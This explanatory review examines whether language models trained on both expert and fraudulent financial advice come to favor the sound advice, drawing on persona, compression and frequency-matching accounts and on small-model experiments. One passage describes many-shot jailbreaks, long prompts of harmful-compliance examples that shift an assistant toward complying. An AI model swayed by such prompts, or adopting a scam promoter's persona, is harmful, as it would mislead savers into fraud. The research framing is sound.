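# Can language models tell expert financial advice from fraudulent advice when they are trained on both?

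## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a collection of documents too large for any person to read. That collection may include a sound guide to index funds, which buy the shares in a market index such as the S&P 500 and rise and fall with it. It may also include a promotion for a fund that claims to pay 40% a year without risk, which no legitimate fund can do. The model learns to predict the words of both, usually without any label showing which one deserves trust. Researchers have asked whether models still come to treat such texts differently, what they rely on when they do, and which training methods help.

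Promotions of this sort cost people a great deal of money. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that Americans reported losing over $7.9 billion to investment scams in 2025, about half of all reported fraud losses. The true total is larger because few victims complain. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put investment fraud losses at $8.6 billion for the same year. IC3 also contributes reports to the FTC's complaint database, so adding the two figures could count some losses twice.

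Investors are not very good at spotting fraud themselves. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025), in *Investors in the United States*, asked 2,861 investors about an opportunity with a "guaranteed, risk-free 25% annual return". Half said they would invest, 21% said no, and the rest were unsure.

Many people have started to ask chatbots about investing. In July 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that four in five of the less experienced had used AI for help with investing. Of the whole group, 56% trusted AI tools, 29% trusted social media influencers, and 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers the financial information AI tools give. Among Americans who manage their own investments, YouGov found that 25% of Generation Z but only 4% of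 baby boomers turn to AI for investment information.

### How the text reaches a model

Language models are trained in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that actually follows would have got a higher probability. This repeats for trillions of pieces. The model is scored only on how well it predicts what the author wrote next, so if a promoter wrote "guaranteed", a model that favoured "possible" scores worse. Taken alone, this procedure rewards a model for reproducing the mixture of claims in its documents. It also rewards any skill at working out what sort of document the text comes from, since a scam and a prospectus continue differently. Without that incentive,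 there would be little reason to expect a model to separate the two.

A model has to rely on *source cues*, meaning anything in a text that hints at who wrote it, such as a web address, a credential, a tone or a format. An explicit label of reliability would be far more useful, but training text almost never has one. Developers gather web pages in bulk, strip out the layout, discard duplicates and obvious junk, and join what remains, often without the addresses. They could keep the addresses, but they usually have no reliability labels to keep because nobody has assessed most of the advice.

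Authors often omit even the disclosures they owe their readers. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, reviewed over a thousand social media communications in an examination of how firms use influencers and referral programs to win customers. It found that 55% did not disclose that they were paid advertisements, according to a report on financial influencers by IOSCO (2025), the international organization of securities regulators. A model trained on those posts would have seen many advertisements presented as personal opinion.

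*Post-training* turns the pretrained model into an assistant. People write example answers for it to imitate, and the developer adds rules. People or other models also compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. Another program learns to predict those choices, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that the program scores highly. These judgements of good and bad apply to the assistant's answers, while the pretraining documents remain unlabelled. A developer may therefore teach an assistant to warn people against a 40% offer without changing much of what the model learned from the promotions.

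Human feedback is also only as reliable as the people who give it. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, started from the worry that training on human approval teaches a model to humour an investor who has already fallen for a scheme. A more basic worry is that raters may not recognise fraud themselves. If they resembled the investors whom Lin and colleagues surveyed, half of them might mark down an answer that advised against an investment offering a guaranteed 25% return. Developers can hire raters who are better at spotting fraud, and written rules do not depend on raters' ability to spot it, but it would be a mistake to treat human feedback as expert labels.

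*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Much of post-training works this way, but people mostly use the word for training done after that, such as when a bank adapts a model to its own products or a researcher trains one on several thousand pieces of reckless advice to see how its behavior changes.

*Retrieval* can change a model's advice without training, so the model's internal numbers stay the same. When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents, for instance through a web search, and adds them to the prompt, the text to which the model responds. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four models from OpenAI's GPT family build investment portfolios for the same invented clients with and without web search. With search, all four spread the money more widely, and three of the four gave different clients noticeably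 more similar portfolios. Retrieval can supply both good and bad sources, so even a well-trained model can encounter a scam page for the first time during a conversation.

### Four abilities under one word

"Distinguish" can mean several things here, and it is easy to quote a result about one of them as if it settled another.

Telling expert advice from fraudulent advice can mean *selective learning*. Suppose the index-fund guide and the promotion contradict each other on whether any fund can guarantee a return. A model trained on both has learned selectively if it *internalizes* the guide's claim more than the promotion's. To internalize a claim is to treat it as true when later answering questions that depend on it. Researchers have to know what went into training to test for this, so they usually write the documents themselves, fill them with invented facts, and control how often each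 source is right. These experiments can show clearly what causes a model to favor one source, but their documents differ somewhat from real financial text.

*Recognition* is the ability to identify the promotion as a probable fraud. It needs no selective learning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) says in its *Updated Investor Alert for Seniors* that a promise of high returns with little or no risk is a "classic warning sign" of investment fraud. A model trained on many such warnings can match a new offer against them, whatever else it has learned from scam pages. Powdthavee's experiment mainly tests recognition. It gave seven chatbots twelve investment scenarios, ranging from an S&P 500 index fund to a scheme with 40% annual returns and zero volatility (no swings in value), and measured how strongly each chatbot warned the investor.

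Most users ask a model where to put their savings and never ask it to judge a scam. They need the model to have *sound defaults*, meaning that it gives good advice when nothing in the prompt points towards either expert or fraudulent text. A model that detects fraud reliably can still lack them. Ross and Lo gave their models 1,000 invented client profiles and a fixed menu of 20 investment products, then fitted a simple statistical model to see which facts about a client predicted the recommendation. For most of the models, the client's own statement of risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little. They measured how narrowly each model used the profile by squaring each fact's share of the weight and adding up the squares, so a score of 1 would mean that a single fact decided everything. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on how much to put into stocks,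 while GPT-5.4 drew on more of the profile. This kind of failure involves no fraud, so a test of fraud warnings would miss it.

The remaining ability is *production on cue*, which means writing either kind of text when a prompt calls for it. A model can write a prospectus on request, and it may also write a post claiming that a coin's price is about to jump, if its post-training permits. A model that does both well must represent the two differently, or it would mix up their styles and claims. In that sense it can tell them apart, but it need not favour either. Researchers use the word *persona* for a kind of author whose way of speaking a model has learned and can reproduce. A model with many personas might adopt the promoter's simply because a user writes like somebody on a trading forum, so production on cue can undermine sound defaults even though it is useful.

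In practice, a model can have some of these abilities without the others because they depend on different parts of training, and no single kind of study covers them all. Experiments with synthetic documents give evidence about selective learning. Tests of finished models mostly measure recognition, but they cannot show where it came from, since pretraining, post-training and explicit rules all affect the same model. Studies of chatbots in use, which count errors in answers to everyday money questions, give evidence about defaults. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice shows how easily its defaults shift, and sometimes which personas it had available.

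### Expert, poor, manipulative and fraudulent advice

Regulators have defined most of the terms this question needs. The natural benchmark for expert advice is the duty that American law places on investment advisers, which the SEC interpreted in the Federal Register (2019). According to the law firm Seward & Kissel's summary of the relevant part, an adviser must have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and give advice that suits the client and is in the client's best interest. The standard concerns how the adviser reaches the recommendation and whom it serves, and does not require the investment to make money.

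Poor advice falls short of the standard, though its author may be honest. IOSCO defines a related offence, *mis-selling*, as a sales practice in which the seller misrepresents a product, deliberately or through negligence, or misleads the customer about whether it is suitable. Negligent mis-selling is poor advice, while deliberate mis-selling can amount to fraud. Poor advice is common outside regulated sales. IOSCO cites a 2023 study by Ali Kakhbod and colleagues of financial influencers on two social media platforms. The study classed 28% of them as skilled, because their tips led to better returns than a benchmark would predict, and 56% as "anti-skilled", because their tips led to worse ones. The unskilled and anti-skilled influencers also had more followers and posted more than the skilled ones. This is a problem for a model that learns from text in bulk, because the more frequent and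 popular advice would tend to be worse.

Manipulative advice is meant to move the price of an asset. The SEC's glossary entry *Market manipulation* defines the practice as artificially affecting the supply of or demand for a security, and lists spreading false or misleading information about a company among the techniques. An older SEC entry, *Manipulation*, explicitly described the conduct as intentional and meant to deceive investors. The best-known form is the pump-and-dump. People who hold a large amount of an asset promote it, often with false claims, until others buy and the price rises, and then they sell to the new buyers. The asset can be real, and some of what they say about it can be true.

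In fraudulent advice, the author also knows that the offer is false and wants the reader's money. IOSCO lists examples from its members: influencers who take large advance payments for trading courses, signals or robots that often do not exist, and others who steer followers to fraudulent platforms.

### Why finance is a hard case

Fraudsters copy the marks of expertise because people would avoid an obvious scam. Regulators told IOSCO of influencers who pose as fund managers at established firms, and of fraudsters who build websites with false addresses or impersonate the regulator itself. These are all forged source cues. Vocabulary is also an unreliable guide. Promoters use the phrase "guaranteed returns", but the SEC also uses it in its alert, to tell investors to avoid anyone who promises them. A model that relied on the words alone would group the warning with the scam.

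Powdthavee sorted the fraudulent scenarios into three bands by difficulty. The easiest promised impossible returns, such as 15% a month, compounded. The middle band held schemes recognizable by their structure, such as the binary options platforms and land-banking deals that regulators have named as frauds. In the hardest band, no single detail rules the offer out, but the overall pattern of returns doesn't match how real funds behave as markets rise and fall. To detect these frauds, a model has to reason about the numbers, and the document's polish can only mislead it.

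Much financial text is also neither sound nor fraudulent. Powdthavee's middle tier contained an unregulated peer-to-peer lending platform, a property fund that invests with borrowed money, and a high-yield corporate bond fund. All three are legitimate, but they warrant a warning. A paid post can also recommend a decent product. Any experiment that divides its documents into true and false leaves out this middle category, which may be where most bad outcomes for ordinary savers begin.

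The same advice can be good for one reader and bad for another. "Put it all in a stock index fund" is defensible for a thirty-year-old with a secure job and an emergency fund, but reckless for someone who needs the money for a house next spring. Ross and Lo accept that no single portfolio is correct for a given client and that reasonable advisers will disagree, so they measured what the models' recommendations depended on instead of grading the portfolios against an answer key. Selective learning faces the same difficulty, because there is often no right answer until someone specifies the client.

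Financial advice is also hard to judge because its results can take years to show. A share tip may look foolish for two years and brilliant in the third, and much of the difference is luck. A scheme that pays early investors with later investors' money can honour every withdrawal for years, and the testimonials from those years are sincere. Text written before the collapse therefore describes a success. A model can learn only from this praise unless enough people write about the collapse afterwards and the model connects their accounts to the earlier praise.

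## What next-word training should do with contradictory sources

Pretraining text often answers the same question in opposite ways. If a saver asks whether to put money into a scheme with a high guaranteed return, a financial planner will almost always answer no and the scheme's promoter will answer yes. To predict the next word on such a page, a model needs an estimate of who is writing and an estimate of what that kind of writer would say next. The rules of probability combine the two:

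$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{\text{source}}P(\text{source}\mid\text{context})\times P(\text{answer}\mid\text{source},\text{context})$$

For each kind of source, the formula multiplies the chance that the source produced the text so far by the chance that it would go on to give this answer. It then adds up the results for all the sources. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The hidden source in that paper, called a concept, is a pattern that runs through a whole document, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. The paper assumes that the model fits its training text exactly. Real models only come close, so the formula describes what training pushes them towards.

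The weight on each source changes as the context grows. By Bayes' rule, a source's weight is proportional to its frequency in the training text times the probability that it would produce this context, so each new clue multiplies the odds between two sources. Xie and colleagues prove that if the concepts are different enough, the weight on the wrong ones shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. A few paragraphs of promotional copy pasted into a prompt could shift the weights substantially.

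The training score penalizes each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It has no term for whether the text is true. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows that context in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats pretraining as estimating the distribution of the training text, including its errors.

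### A worked example

Suppose experts wrote 60% of the pages about a certain kind of scheme and promoters wrote the other 40%, and suppose experts write "invest" 2% of the time and promoters 95%. If nothing in the context hints at the author, the probability of "invest" is 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.392, or about 39%.

If 90% of experts and 10% of promoters display a credential, such as the initials of a professional qualification, then experts' pages with the credential make up 54% of all pages and promoters' pages with it make up 4%. A page with the credential is therefore 93% likely to be an expert's, and the probability of "invest" falls to 8%. If 80% of promoters then copy the credential, the probability of "invest" returns to 37%.

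| What the context shows | Chance that an expert is writing | Probability of "invest" |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the author | 60% | 39% |
| Credential, which 10% of promoters display | 93% | 8% |
| No credential, when 10% of promoters display it | 14% | 82% |
| Credential, which 80% of promoters display | 63% | 37% |

The cue raises the probability of the promoters' answer, "invest", in contexts that look like promoters' pages and lowers it elsewhere. Averaged over all pages, the probability stays at 39%.

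Without a cue, the average penalty for predicting this answer is 0.97 bits (using logarithms to base 2). A model that always used the experts' 2% would average 2.23 bits, because it would incur a large penalty on almost every promotion. Using the credential lowers the average to 0.53 bits while few promoters have it, and a model that could always identify the source would reach 0.20. Training therefore rewards a model for identifying who is writing, and penalizes it for predicting sound advice on a promoter's page. Once 80% of promoters copy the credential, using it lowers the penalty only from 0.97 to 0.95 bits, and the model would gain more from some other cue.

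Small networks can learn to infer the author in this way. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. Of the articles that the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Setting the initial state to the average for A articles made the network produce A statements 89% of the time.

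Andreas argues that we have no reason to expect a model trained on contradictory sources to hold beliefs as a whole, since the beliefs belong to the writers it imitates. If so, we can't say whether a pretrained model "believes" in a 40% scheme without specifying the context.

### Frequency matching

The simplest prediction is *frequency matching*, in which a model gives each competing answer a probability equal to its frequency in training, whether or not the answer is true. When the context contains cues about the source, the model matches the frequencies for that context, as in the example. Frequency matching favors unskilled influencers over skilled ones because the unskilled ones produce more content.

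An early benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), seemed to show the effect. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories that include finance. The questions test for *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that are likely in the training text. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, against 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful remark about glass, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

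Frequency matching would explain this, because a larger model fits its training text more closely, including its superstitions. The test was somewhat biased against the largest GPT-3, though, because Lin, Hilton and Evans tried their first questions on it and dropped those it consistently got right, leaving 437 that it tended to get wrong. But they did not select questions against the GPT-Neo/J models, and the largest of those was still 17% less truthful than a model in the same family one-sixtieth its size.

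Truthfulness starts to rise again beyond a certain model size, according to a 2022 follow-up by Jason Wei and colleagues cited in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). Kalai and colleagues also list several post-training methods that reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. The 2021 result is best read as a finding about early models that mostly imitated web text, not as a guide to how a current assistant will answer.

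A language model can give false answers that it didn't copy from its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-fitted pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every page is accurate. The annual fee of an obscure fund is a fact of this kind, and a model could misstate it without having trained on a dishonest page. A wrong answer about money is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from promoters.

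### The persona hypothesis

Unlike counting answers, Joshi and colleagues' *persona hypothesis* can be used to predict what a model will do with a scheme that no training page mentions. They propose that a model infers from the context whether the author belongs to a group of generally truthful or untruthful writers, represents that group internally, and continues the text accordingly. In their account, this is possible only if the truthful writers in the training text share recognizable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts.

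They first looked for such personas in Alpaca, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions. A simple classifier used Alpaca's internal state, recorded after a TruthfulQA question but before any answer, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing but not reliable.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training it on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness. When Joshi and colleagues left an entire group of specialized subjects, including finance and economics, out of the training examples, truthfulness on those subjects still rose.

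This is decent evidence that something general changed in the model, but it may not have been the model's ability to tell true from false. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. A model that had only learned to say "no" more often would also score well on a test made up of investment scams.

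Joshi and colleagues tested the condition about shared features in an experiment with synthetic data. They gave each of several arithmetic symbols a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. Several "agents", each labelled with a name tag, then produced equations, using the true meanings at different rates. In one version of the data, agents A and B were mostly right about all four symbols and agent C was mostly wrong. In the other version, each of the three was right about only two symbols, with little overlap between them. Four more agents, ranging from untruthful to truthful, appeared in the data with only three of the symbols. Joshi and colleagues then checked what a small model predicted for these agents on the fourth symbol.

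When the data contained a consistently truthful group, the model predicted true answers on the new symbol for the truthful newcomer and false ones for the untruthful newcomer. Without such a group, the results varied widely. The model even predicted false answers for the most truthful newcomer, because the known agent most like it was wrong about the new symbol. With a truthful group, classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal state, whichever agent's equation it was completing. The model apparently computed both answers and used the agent's persona to select which one to output.

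Financial text is harder in several ways. The name tags identified the writer, whereas scammers hide who they are. The true and false meanings were equally easy to compute. The truthful agents also agreed on almost everything, unlike honest financial advisers.

Fraudsters who imitate experts also blur the very features that would keep the two personas apart. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe a way to separate them that does not depend on style. They suggest that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that detects one can lower its confidence in the next. In 2,913 annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. (These labels mark events that certainly did not happen, which is not quite the same as a writer's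 false claims.)

To test whether training would teach a model to use the pattern, they trained a one-layer model on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. The model memorized the correct facts quickly. Only much later did its internal state begin to separate true sequences from false ones, and around the same time it became less confident in the correct second fact after a false first one. The pretrained model Llama 3 8B was similarly sensitive, giving the correct next answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

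The model would therefore give less weight to the later claims on a scam page that makes an obvious mistake early on, but a careful fraudster avoids such mistakes. Another problem is that the experiment treats the most common answer for a given subject as the "true" one. The most common answer is correct for the capital of France, but nearly all the text about a cryptocurrency that launched last week may come from people who hold it, so the most common claims about it may be false.

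### The compression argument

Neither account so far gives a reason for training to favor claims because they are true. The compression argument is meant to provide one. Krestnikov (2026) presents it in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using the principle of *minimum description length*. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes few bits to store. The principle favors the description of the data that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the description itself and the data encoded with its help.

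A model might be trained on mathematical problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The correct solutions all follow from a few rules, so the model can store the rules and derive the answers. If the wrong solutions are random slips, the model has to memorize each one, and with limited capacity it should end up predicting the correct solutions better. That advantage disappears if the wrong solutions all follow one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) into ab + c, because the false rule takes about as many bits to store as the true one. Such wrong solutions form a *coherent falsehood*, a set of false statements that follow one consistent rule or story.

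The model also has to store which system, true or false, supplied each answer. It doesn't need to store this when the context clearly identifies the source. Cues that help a model distinguish promoters from experts may therefore also reduce how much it must store to learn the promoters' claims in full. Krestnikov's tests only partly support the argument, and Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they have established.

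### What the accounts predict for scam text

Scam text is often repetitive and consistent. Promoters reuse scripts, and the scripts tend to make the same claims: returns are guaranteed, the method is secret, places are limited and withdrawals are easy.

If a model matches the frequencies in its training data, a fraudulent script copied to 500 websites counts 500 times unless the developer removes the duplicates, and many lightly reworded copies could escape removal. Repetition can also help savers, because warnings about a famous fraud may far outnumber its surviving advertisements.

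Under the persona hypothesis, repetition makes scams easier to recognize. The model can use stock phrases to learn to represent a distinct kind of promoter, and it should apply what it has learned to schemes it has not seen. It can also imitate that promoter whenever a prompt resembles a promoter's page. An unusual scam written in the sober style of a fund prospectus would be the most dangerous, because the model might group its author with the experts.

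The compression argument implies that training will not filter out the script, because one false story that covers every scheme takes little space to store. Training should favor true statements only over scattered inventions, such as the made-up profits in individual testimonials. A model can learn the claim of a guaranteed 40% return, despite its conflict with bond yields, the records of real funds and much other text, by storing it as something that promoters write. The conflict would make the claim harder to learn only if the model also used it outside promoters' pages.

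Experiments can distinguish the three accounts. If true answers and random false ones appear equally often, with no cue to which are true, frequency matching predicts an even split and compression predicts a preference for the truth. If the false answers instead follow a coherent rule, both predict an even split. Only the persona hypothesis directly predicts how an author's record on one product should affect the model's answers about another.

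### What post-training would change

These accounts describe a pretrained model, but savers talk to an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the assistant is one of many characters the model learned to simulate in pretraining. Their formal version starts with a distribution over personas the assistant might have, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones, and treats each post-training example as evidence. When training rewards an answer that a helpful adviser would give, the helpful persona gains weight, and personas that would have answered differently lose weight.

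Post-training still leaves a distribution over personas, so "selecting one persona" is a simplification. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that post-training raises the expert's weight in the earlier example from 60% to 99%. The probability of "invest" falls to 3%. If a user then writes a prompt that is 100 times more likely to come before a promoter's answer than an expert's, the odds between the two become nearly even, and the probability of "invest" rises to 49%. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks in this way, saying that a long prompt full of examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests becomes overwhelming evidence that it complies with everything.

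Several findings fit this account. Marks and colleagues cite two of them. One is a direction in models' internal states that separates assistant-like characters from others and exists before post-training. The other is a "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after training on stories with opposing pairs of characters, an assistant behaves like the character that more closely resembles an assistant. The effect appeared in the first turn of a conversation, though less often than in longer conversations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies the idea to training by adding a chosen persona's reflections to the pretraining documents, so that post-training can attach the assistant to that persona instead of to a random mix.

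*Represented but misread* (2026) gives more ambiguous support. The pretrained models OLMo 2 and Apertus were poor at judging negated statements about which country a city is in, even though a classifier could use their internal states to separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Fine-tuning on example answers fixed the models' judgments and left the internal separation as good as before. This suggests that post-training can get a model to use what it already represents, but the result could be explained without personas if the model just got better at handling questions. On a more varied set of facts, post-training changed most of the models' answers only slightly, and in OLMo 3 it worsened both the answers and the internal separation.

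The strictest version of the account, in which an assistant remains a pure predictor of text with new weights on its personas, is probably wrong. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that post-trained models were consistently worse at predicting ordinary text than the pretrained models they came from, and that further training on text prediction did not close the gap. Marks and colleagues themselves report other evidence against the strict version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude prefers and one that it strongly disprefers. A pure predictor should favor neither outcome, but Claude gave the preferred one a probability of 88% and the other 1%, whereas its pretrained version was typically close to even.

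Marks and colleagues do not claim that personas explain everything an assistant does. They attribute many strange mistakes to poor simulation of the assistant's character, which is plausible but makes the account harder to refute. Financial advice would provide a fairer test. If post-training selects an honest and careful persona, training on examples unrelated to money should also improve investment advice. The account would be much weaker if the model improved only on the topics in the training examples.

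## Experiments that train models on unlabelled contradictions

Mathematics is well suited to testing how contradictions in pretraining data affect a model, because a program can check every answer. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on problems that came with both right and wrong solutions.

### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

The main collection had 5,000 problems. Each appeared twice with identical wording, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which comes to 2x + 15. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random, unrelated errors, so this one might end in 2x + 11. In another, the errors were coherent because the wrong solutions all followed a false rule of algebra. No label or other cue showed which solution was right.

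Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the probabilities a model gives to a right solution and a wrong one. This pairwise test favors the truth when errors can take many forms. Suppose half of the training text gives the right answer to a problem and the other half gives one of ten equally common wrong answers. A model that only matches frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer then gets the higher probability in every comparison, although the model has no preference for it.

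Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of the right solution and every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced, then calculated the right solution's share of the total. Frequency matching would give exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. With random errors, models with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave the right solution a share of 59.0%. The share was 59.4% with a second collection, in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution. On the pairwise test, the right solution won in 87.4% of problems, which overstates the preference about fourfold when both figures are measured from 50%.

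The evidence is mixed for smaller models. On the second collection, models with 12 and 26 million parameters also gave the right solution more than half of the probability. On the main collection, the right solution got 44% from the model with 26 million parameters and only 19% from the one with 3.5 million. The small models had not learned the mathematics well enough to concentrate their probability on the right solution, so these low figures don't mean that they prefer errors. Even in a control with no wrong solutions in training, the smallest model gave the right solution only 64%.

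The preference for right solutions disappeared when the false ones followed a coherent rule. The right solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% on the main collection, and 50.1% on the second collection at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% on the main collection to length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result when a fixed scheme replaced the names and other details in the false copies. Models ranked the true paragraph first in 46% to 49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

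Users see only the answer that a model writes, not these shares. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions, choosing the most probable next piece of text each time, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems and those trained with the coherent rule solved 35.5%. Some of that gap doesn't require a preference for the truth. Random errors spread their probability over many wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most probable one even if the errors are more probable in total. For somebody asking a chatbot about money, this effect may matter more than the nine-point preference.

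### When the false answers outnumber the true ones

Krestnikov also varied the proportions of correct and coherent false solutions in the smallest model's training data. When the two were equally common, the model ranked the false solution first in 53% of pairs. That rose to 72% when 60% of the solutions were false, and to 90% when 80% were. Because these figures count problems rather than measure probabilities, a model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would rank the false solution first every time once it was in the majority. The remaining 28% and 10% therefore probably reflect imperfect learning more than any resistance to the falsehood.

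Right answers fared better against a majority of random errors. With four different wrong solutions for every right one, a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give the right solution a share of 20%, but models with 86 million parameters gave it 36%. With two wrong solutions, they gave it 45% instead of 33%, so the preference for right solutions did not weaken as the number of wrong ones grew. Each figure comes from only two training runs, and the excess over frequency matching is smaller when the right and wrong solutions are equally long.

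### Errors that a model can predict

The compression argument implies that a model should favour a false system less the more bits the system takes to describe. Krestnikov claimed to have found this in the first version of the paper but has since withdrawn the claim. One of the experiments behind it applied several false rules to problems at random. Going from two rules to ten raised the right solution's success on the pairwise test from 79% to 90%, but lowered its share of the total probability from 48% to 39%. The extra rules had only given the model more wrong answers to divide its probability among, so the higher pairwise score did not show a growing preference for the truth.

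Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that coherent errors push accuracy below chance and that models of every size prefer truth to random errors.

On the current evidence, whether a model can predict the error matters more. In a further test, each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was off by one of ten fixed amounts. The last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount, so a model could learn the pattern. Other versions used a harder pattern, a random error or a single false rule. The table gives the right answer's share for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Frequency matching would give a share between 50% and 51.3%.

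| What determined the wrong answer | Right answer's share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| A calculation that the models failed to learn | 53.2% to 56.1% |
| One false rule for every problem | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| The last digits of two or three numbers (tested only up to 474 million parameters) | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.1% to 44.7% |

Right answers had an advantage only when the models could not predict the errors. When the errors followed a pattern, the right answer had a low share of the probability, but still almost twice that of the particular wrong answer the pattern called for, so the result does not show that the models adopted the predictable falsehood. The share was low because probability was spread over the other wrong answers, which may only mean that the models were less sure of the arithmetic. The training problems also differed between the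 versions. There was an exception in a separate experiment, where the models favoured the right answer, at 55.6%, over the one given by a single false rule. Krestnikov leaves open which property of the rule explains this.

All of these models are small by current standards, and nearly all of the training text was mathematics. In ordinary documents, true and false claims rarely appear in identical contexts, so a model has more cues for telling them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small model that learned to separate true sequences from false ones when falsehoods came in pairs. They also varied how much of the training text was false. With 1% false text, the separation appeared after around 7,500 training steps. With 0.1% it appeared later, and with none it never appeared. The separation also emerged in somewhat larger networks that they trained on factual statements in plain English.

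A model may therefore need some false text to learn the difference between true and false, and a developer who deleted every scam page might lose something useful. But the falsehoods in these experiments were random substitutions, and in the mathematics experiments models also favoured right answers over random errors. The same separation might not emerge with falsehoods that were consistent with each other.

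### Formal style and correct spelling

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use another clue in ordinary documents, their style, to choose between conflicting facts. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two life histories with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. For example, one history might appear in five texts written like newspaper articles and the other in five written like passages from a novel. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B, a pretrained model from 2023, on both sets of texts. Then they put each version of a fact into a short, plain sentence and checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Each side had only one version of the facts, so this test avoids the split vote that distorted the mathematics test.

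The model favored the newspaper's version over the novel's 64% of the time and over a social media post's 61% of the time, where 50% would mean style made no difference. It favored scientific reports about as often as newspapers, and correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones about 60% of the time. When the texts didn't conflict, the model also learned faster from the formal ones.

These averages are modest, and the results vary widely between types of fact. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. When Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the score fell to 57% for birth dates and rose from 64% to 84% for university subjects, so the results for single facts seem to depend heavily on wording. The average barely changed, however. If the model had simply inferred a source from the context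 and repeated that source's claims, the novelistic wording should have made it favour the novels' versions. It didn't do so overall, although one short sentence is a weak cue.

The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family and was 77% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, scored 57% and 60%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the preference arises because models learn in pretraining which styles tend to agree with the rest of the text. They tested this by adding neutral texts that supported one side's facts about some of the people and measuring the preference on other people. The preference for newspapers vanished when newspapers and novels had equal support, and reversed when novels had nine times as much. Invented newspaper names had a similar effect, which makes this work a precursor to the experiments that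 tag documents by source.

This is a kind of selective learning, but the model selected for agreement with the majority. A model gives more weight to text in a formal style only as long as most formal text agrees with the rest of the training text. A fraudster who writes like a fund manager would therefore benefit because honest writers use the same style.

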